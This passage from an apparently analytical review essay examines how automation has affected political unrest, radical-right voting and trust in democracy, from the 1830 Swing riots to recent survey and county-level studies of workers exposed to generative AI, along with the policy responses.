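Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income when it was done by hand. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys to locate these machines, and compares their locations with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with machines and 13.6 percent of those without. Winter unemployment was 7.6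 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, with no difference in summer.

The comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or if something else caused both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, as expected if clay affected riots only by discouraging machines. Before 1830, soil had no clear relationship with unrest.

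On average, after allowing for other differences, parishes entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with no heavy soil. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 6.4 extra riots per recorded machine. That figure overstates the effect of each actual machine because the records missed many of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of those. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, each actual machine would have added about 0.7 riots.

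Machines caused less unrest where people had alternatives. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those farther away. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers could once keep a cow or sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive because they could not use the soil method for them.

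Machines had been spreading quickly since about 1810, so they also can't explain why the riots began in 1830. Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium all came that year. Machines seem to have made parishes more likely to riot once something else had set off the unrest.

The episode is good evidence that labor-saving technology can cause violence, but the conditions were unusually harsh. Threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties, and machines took it away quickly without creating skilled jobs. Most laborers also could not vote. Caprettini and Voth contrast threshing machines with recent technologies, which have affected smaller groups more gradually and often created skilled jobs. American telephone operators and dockworkers lost work to machines in the twentieth century, but Frey and colleagues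 note that most workers at the time could move into better-paid jobs.

### Trust in government

The evidence on trust is much thinner. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. These answers don't quite measure trust in institutions, because people can be unhappy with how democracy is working and still accept election results and court rulings.

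Voting against the government is also different from rejecting the political system, since elections exist partly to let voters replace governments they dislike. In *It's the robots, stupid*, Van Overbeke (2024) found that workers at high risk of automation were more likely to vote against governing parties. They were less likely to do so if they had a permanent contract, more education or co-determination rights, which give employees a say in how their company is run.

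### Culture and immigration as rival explanations

Many researchers think people vote for the radical right mainly because they oppose immigration or cultural change. Anelli and colleagues found that the link between robots and radical-right voting remained after they controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and feelings of status threat. These controls are hard to interpret because, if poor job prospects make some people more hostile to immigrants, controlling for that hostility removes part of automation's effect from the estimate.

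Economic and cultural explanations may therefore describe different steps in the same process. In *The Politics of Social Status*, Gidron and Hall connect them through status, which depends on both a person's job and how much society values people like them. *Who Is Left Behind* distinguishes losing economic status from becoming financially worse off, and finds that losing status increases support for the radical right. It concludes that economic and cultural explanations complement each other.

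Voters may also blame the wrong cause. According to Gallego and Kurer, economists generally agree that technology did more than offshoring or immigration to polarize jobs, yet people who lose out seem to blame trade and immigrants at least in part. Automation is complicated and hard to see, people find explanations based on conflict between groups more convincing, and politicians can gain more by campaigning against foreigners than against software. *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* examines such mistakes in a survey of about 15,000 people in six European countries and attributes them more to concern about status than to rational calculation.

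Automation could therefore increase the anti-immigrant vote without voters ever mentioning machines. This makes the theory harder to test, because voters' stated reasons can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that the study documents one process within an "inherently multi-causal phenomenon."

### Parties, electoral rules and welfare

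Automation can shift votes only toward parties that compete for them. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, note that politicians have emphasized technology less than other economic shocks, although they have a growing incentive to campaign on it. In a 2017 Pew survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 58 percent of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper than people.

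Unions may once have steered such discontent toward the left, and Stanig suspects that their decline is one reason it moved to the right instead. In later work on 15 West European countries, Anelli and colleagues found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. Jobs had moved from industries with strong unions to those with weak ones, while membership within the exposed industries did not clearly decline. Automation may therefore affect politics partly by weakening unions.

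The effect of a small shift in votes depends on electoral rules. Under proportional representation, a party that gains 1 percent of the vote gains roughly 1 percent of the seats. Under Michigan's winner-take-all rule, Trump won all 16 of the state's electoral votes in 2016 by a margin of 10,704 votes.

Evidence is mixed on whether welfare spending reduces the backlash. Gallego and Kurer report that in Gingrich's study, routine workers were no less likely to vote for populists in countries with more generous early retirement, more public services or stronger job protection. Kurer suggests that traditional welfare policy may be ineffective because benefits replace lost income but not lost status. But Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, and that unrest is much more likely without them.

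The two sides are partly discussing different outcomes. Gingrich measured votes for populist parties, while Voth drew on riots by laborers who had lost much of their winter income. Unemployment benefits could prevent that kind of desperation but do little for a machine operator who has a steady wage but feels that the job is no longer valued much.

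## What AI exposure implies for political stability during the transition

In studies of earlier automation, the workers who moved to the radical right were mostly in factories. Generative AI affects office workers, who have shown little sign yet of a similar backlash. Research on the politics of AI-exposed workers consists of surveys, a few experiments and a comparison of American counties. Almost all of it concerns votes and attitudes rather than unrest. Much of it also predates agents that can finish a day's work unaided, so it is a poor guide to how people would react to widespread job loss.

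### Exposed workers and workers who feel replaceable

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) combines existing data from Western Europe with new experiments. People in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, left-wing parties and the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that these workers expect AI to raise their earnings without making job loss much more likely, so they have less use for the bigger welfare state that the left and, increasingly, the populist right promise. But exposed workers also tend to be better paid, which gives them reason to oppose redistribution regardless of AI.

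*How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* reports the opposite. In European Social Survey data from 26 countries, workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to support radical-right parties, apparently because they trusted politics less and blamed migration for their problems. The two results may concern different technologies. The European surveys predate ChatGPT, and the paper bases its exposure scores on patents. Such scores can rank occupations quite differently from other measures of AI exposure.

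Feeling replaceable is different from working in an exposed occupation. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) uses a survey from late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, that asked about 23,000 people in 27 countries whether a robot, software or AI was likely to replace them within five years. About a third said yes, both among graduates and among people without degrees. Graduates who felt replaceable were about 3 percentage points more likely than other graduates to support a populist-right party. Among people without degrees, there was no clear difference.

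Knotz's result differs from that of the earlier European survey, which linked fear for one's own job to left-wing voting. The correlation Knotz found may also not be causal, since pessimistic people might both expect to lose their jobs and favor populists. Knotz's and Lall's results could both hold if exposed workers are calmer than average as a group, but those who feel threatened move toward the populist right. If more exposed workers came to feel threatened, the pattern Lall found could weaken or reverse.

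That group may already be sizable. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed British workers and found that 24 percent expected AI to harm their own job prospects, while 10 percent expected to gain. The two groups supported redistribution about equally but disagreed about immigration and about investment in education and training.

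### American counties with AI jobs

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compared growth in the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills with voting in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections across 2,715 American counties. Where that share grew by roughly one extra advertisement in a thousand, the Democratic vote share was 3.4 percentage points higher than otherwise expected. Robot adoption, by contrast, was associated with Republican gains in 2016.

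Antoniades and colleagues think AI hiring improved local economies, so moderate voters rewarded the party of the sitting president, Joe Biden. The Democratic gain was about 5 points in Republican strongholds and about 2 points in Democratic strongholds, where the share of graduates, who tend to vote Democratic, also rose.

The study measures where employers wanted AI specialists, not where AI could replace people, so it can't show how clerks or programmers exposed to AI voted. A Republican president might have received some of the same reward. The effect also looks too large for its supposed cause, since one job advertisement in a thousand can't directly change many voters' circumstances. Counties that attracted AI jobs probably differed in other ways that mattered in 2024, although Antoniades and colleagues controlled for many of them and found no comparable effect between 2016 and 2020.

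### Why exposed workers may see themselves as winners

In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia asked 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing texts and answer questions about a difficult passage (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

People in the ChatGPT group were no more afraid of losing their jobs. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them or do more good than harm, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a threat to humanity or want the government to limit it. But they were more supportive of government training programs and placed themselves further left.

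Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more worried. They now suggest that users expected to do well themselves but wanted the government to help others who might not. This explanation fits the answers, but they proposed it after seeing them. The move to the left could also be partly an artifact, because participants rated their politics just after answering questions about social policy. In the version published in 2025, Haslberger and colleagues emphasize the increase in support for training.

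People who spend half an hour with a helpful tool learn what it can do for them, but not what their employer will do with it. Most experienced workers in exposed jobs have kept those jobs, so their optimism has been reasonable. That optimism may not last, because in the expertise models pay can rise for years and then fall abruptly, and political attitudes could change just as suddenly. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that people may feel more at risk as firms use more capable AI and it becomes clearer who is losing out.

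### If clerical workers lose

Who turns against the established parties will depend partly on who loses from AI automation. The employment evidence is still consistent with several possibilities, and applying the older political findings to any of them is conjecture.

If AI repeats job polarization by shrinking middle-paid office work, the losers would be mainly clerks, secretaries and administrative assistants. Kurer's findings about routine workers should apply best to this group. They suggest that clerks who stayed in shrinking departments would be open to right-wing populists, while those who became unemployed would be more likely to stop voting.

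AI may not shift votes toward the populist right as much as robots did. The robot studies mostly concern male-dominated factory work, but most of the clerical workers who would find it hardest to recover from job loss are women. Knotz found that women were less likely than otherwise similar men to support the populist right. A decline in clerical work might therefore lead to more abstention, or more votes for the left, than the decline of car plants did.

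### If graduates lose

Demand could instead shift away from graduates, as Liu and colleagues forecast. Skilled British workers who gained from computers became more likely to support the governing party. Professionals whose pay stagnated would not have that reason to support it, so whichever party governs could lose support.

It is less clear that graduates would turn to the radical right. They tend to hold more liberal views, and the shift Knotz found is small. Suppose graduates cast 40 percent of votes and the share who feel replaceable rises from a third to two-thirds. If each newly worried graduate became 3 percentage points more likely to support a populist-right party, the party would gain about 0.4 points nationally. That could decide a close election but would not transform a party system.

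The larger effect might be on people without degrees, if graduates pushed them into worse jobs, as Beaudry and colleagues think happened after 2000. The angriest voters might then be people whose own work AI had not affected, and a study that compared voters by their exposure to AI would miss them.

### If young people can't get started

The third possibility already has some support in the employment data, which show less hiring of young people into exposed jobs. A graduate who trained as a programmer but works in a shop has lost an expected career rather than a job. Anelli and colleagues' measure of exposure suits such cases well because it counts people who never got the work they would once have had. Kurer's account does not apply to them because it concerns workers who keep a declining job.

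*From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese 2025) uses the British Election Study, a repeated survey of the same voters, to follow people who were students before ChatGPT's release up to 2024. Students in fields whose job prospects were more exposed to AI became slightly more supportive of redistribution on two of three exposure measures. The change was under 0.03 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of exposure. Their support for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, did not increase. Their support for Labour rose by about 1 percentage point, but on only one of the three measures. Labour was in opposition for most of the period, so that increase may have been a vote against the government.

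These effects are tiny, but many of the students had barely begun looking for work. Those who spend years in jobs they didn't want may react more strongly. The Swing riots are a poor guide to what they would do, because these graduates can vote and are less likely to be destitute than the rioters were.

### What differs from earlier automation

The speed of job losses could matter more for political stability than their number. If 4 of every 100 workers in an occupation retire or leave each year, employers can cut jobs by 4 percent a year without dismissing anyone. If they cut 15 percent in one year, they have to dismiss 11 of every 100 workers. During earlier computerization, routine work declined mostly in the slower way, as workers retired or left. Generative AI has spread through workplaces quickly, but it has not yet brought mass layoffs.

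Exposed office work is also spread more widely than car plants or textile mills, which should limit the kind of local collapse that followed import competition in some towns. But if dispersed anger shifts the vote by even 1 point nationwide, it could decide every close district, whereas a 10-point swing in one industrial region changes results only there.

Professionals such as lawyers and doctors have licensing rules and professional associations that farm laborers and many factory workers lacked, and they can lobby for limits on what AI may do. An essay in UnHerd predicts that politics will become far more volatile as AI threatens college-educated office workers. But politics could also become less volatile, because people who can protect themselves through regulation have less reason to attack the system. Customers might then pay higher prices, and clerks, who have no licenses to protect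 them, might remain exposed to automation.

Some of the gains from AI will go to shareholders. Well-paid professionals are more likely than clerks to own shares, so they may recover part of a lost salary through their savings. Colantone's suggestion of taxing the firms that gain could apply to AI too, but a country whose workers lose jobs to a foreign company's AI may find that company's profits hard to tax.

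### Surplus graduates

The best-known argument that disappointed graduates are dangerous comes from Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history. He argues that waves of political instability follow when an oversupply of labor lowers living standards and causes "elite overproduction," in which more people aspire to elite positions than there are positions for them. In passages quoted by the Dublin Review of Books, he describes an "explosive combination" of poor people, who supply the energy for revolt, and frustrated elites, who supply the organization.

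AI could create a surplus of graduates by removing professional posts, even if the number of graduates didn't grow. Suppose 1,000 graduates compete for 900 posts, so 100 miss out. If AI removes a tenth of the posts, 190 miss out, nearly twice as many. Fewer would be disappointed if some lowered their ambitions or found something else they liked.

Turchin forecast well in advance that American instability might peak around 2020. His supporters cite this forecast, and an interviewer at the Hoover Institution told him that he seemed to have been right. The forecast was impressive, but one success is weak evidence for a theory, especially one based on a cycle with only three earlier American peaks, around 1870, 1920 and 1970.

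Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* calls the thesis "conceptually confused and empirically false," and Compact also criticizes it as vague. If everyone with a degree counts as a would-be elite, the theory covers a large part of the population, but if only people seeking high office count, a shortage of junior programming jobs has little to do with it.

A review in Advisor Perspectives (2023) makes a more testable objection. If frustrated graduates were behind American populism, Donald Trump should do best among people with degrees, but he does worst among them. Turchin answers that disaffected members of the elite, including Steve Bannon and J.D. Vance, lead the movement. The reviewer replies that educated, eloquent people lead most mass movements, good and bad.

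The voting figures count against a simple version of the theory, but disappointed graduates could also move left. Turchin has interpreted Zohran Mamdani's victory in the 2025 New York mayoral election partly as an expression of their anger. This interpretation makes the theory harder to refute, and winning a city election is not political breakdown. Schroeder and coauthors (2025) propose a different model of political crisis that emphasizes the limits of postwar welfare states instead of surplus elites.

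Even if the theory is right, it doesn't clearly predict a crisis from AI, because it requires hardship among ordinary people as well as surplus elites. If AI lowered demand for graduates while low-paid workers gained, as several wage models predict, only the surplus of elites would be present. The danger would be greater if graduates were unemployed and pay also fell for everyone they compete with.

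### Public opinion and political parties

The public is pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Among respondents who had not read any political message about AI, 66 percent expected AI to reduce employment, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

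People are less pessimistic about their own work. University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries, in which about a third saw generative AI as an opportunity for their jobs, a third as a threat and a third as both. In the United States, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that 14.1 percent of Democrats and 13.1 percent of Republicans thought technology was likely to eliminate their own job within five years. Democrats used AI more at work, but differences in education, industry and occupation explained the gap in use. In a later version of the paper, fear of job loss is the only partisan difference that such factors do not explain.

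People who worried about other workers were more likely to vote for the populist right in the earlier European survey, but among the British ChatGPT users they were apparently more likely to hold left-wing views. Widespread pessimism about AI could therefore help either the populist right or the left, depending on which party first offers a convincing explanation and remedy.

Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation barely featured in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe and the United States. Their experiment suggests a reason. Respondents who read an optimistic or balanced political statement about AI became about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. The statements also tended to move people away from their existing views, which reduced polarization. Almost 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about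 3 percent did.

Pessimism about AI's effect on work may damage trust in democracy before many jobs disappear. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI replaced more work than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. In experiments in Britain and the United States, with about 1,200 people each, participants who read that AI replaces workers reported less trust in democracy than those who read that it creates work, and were less willing to get involved in decisions about AI.

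The experiments show that the message itself can lower trust, at least briefly, but not that the effect lasts or leads to unrest. People who withdraw from politics are unlikely to riot, but they leave decisions about AI to a smaller and less representative group.

### Policies to cushion job loss

No study has yet tested whether a policy reduces political backlash from AI, and the evidence on welfare from earlier automation is mixed.

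People who expect to lose out and people who expect to gain seem to want different help. Research that Knotz cites found that workers who feel vulnerable to technology prefer unemployment benefits and taxes on robots to training, perhaps because benefits help immediately and training may never help. The British participants who had just used ChatGPT did not feel threatened, and they became more supportive of training. A government that listens mainly to confident professionals could therefore fund courses that worried clerks don't want.

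Some voters would rather slow the technology down. Haslberger and colleagues describe a Spanish experiment in which information about the risks of technology raised support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating people who lose out. Battiston and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which workers watched a language model do one of the main tasks in their own job. Watching this affected their views on AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not on ordinary redistribution.

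Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted measures that can adapt as the effects of AI become clearer, rather than one sweeping intervention. That is sensible while it is unclear which workers AI will hurt. Laid-off clerks can use unemployment benefits and help finding another employer. Graduates who have never been hired often don't qualify for those benefits, so subsidies for firms that train beginners would reach them better. Professionals whose pay stagnates may never qualify for either kind of help, and they could still vote against the government.
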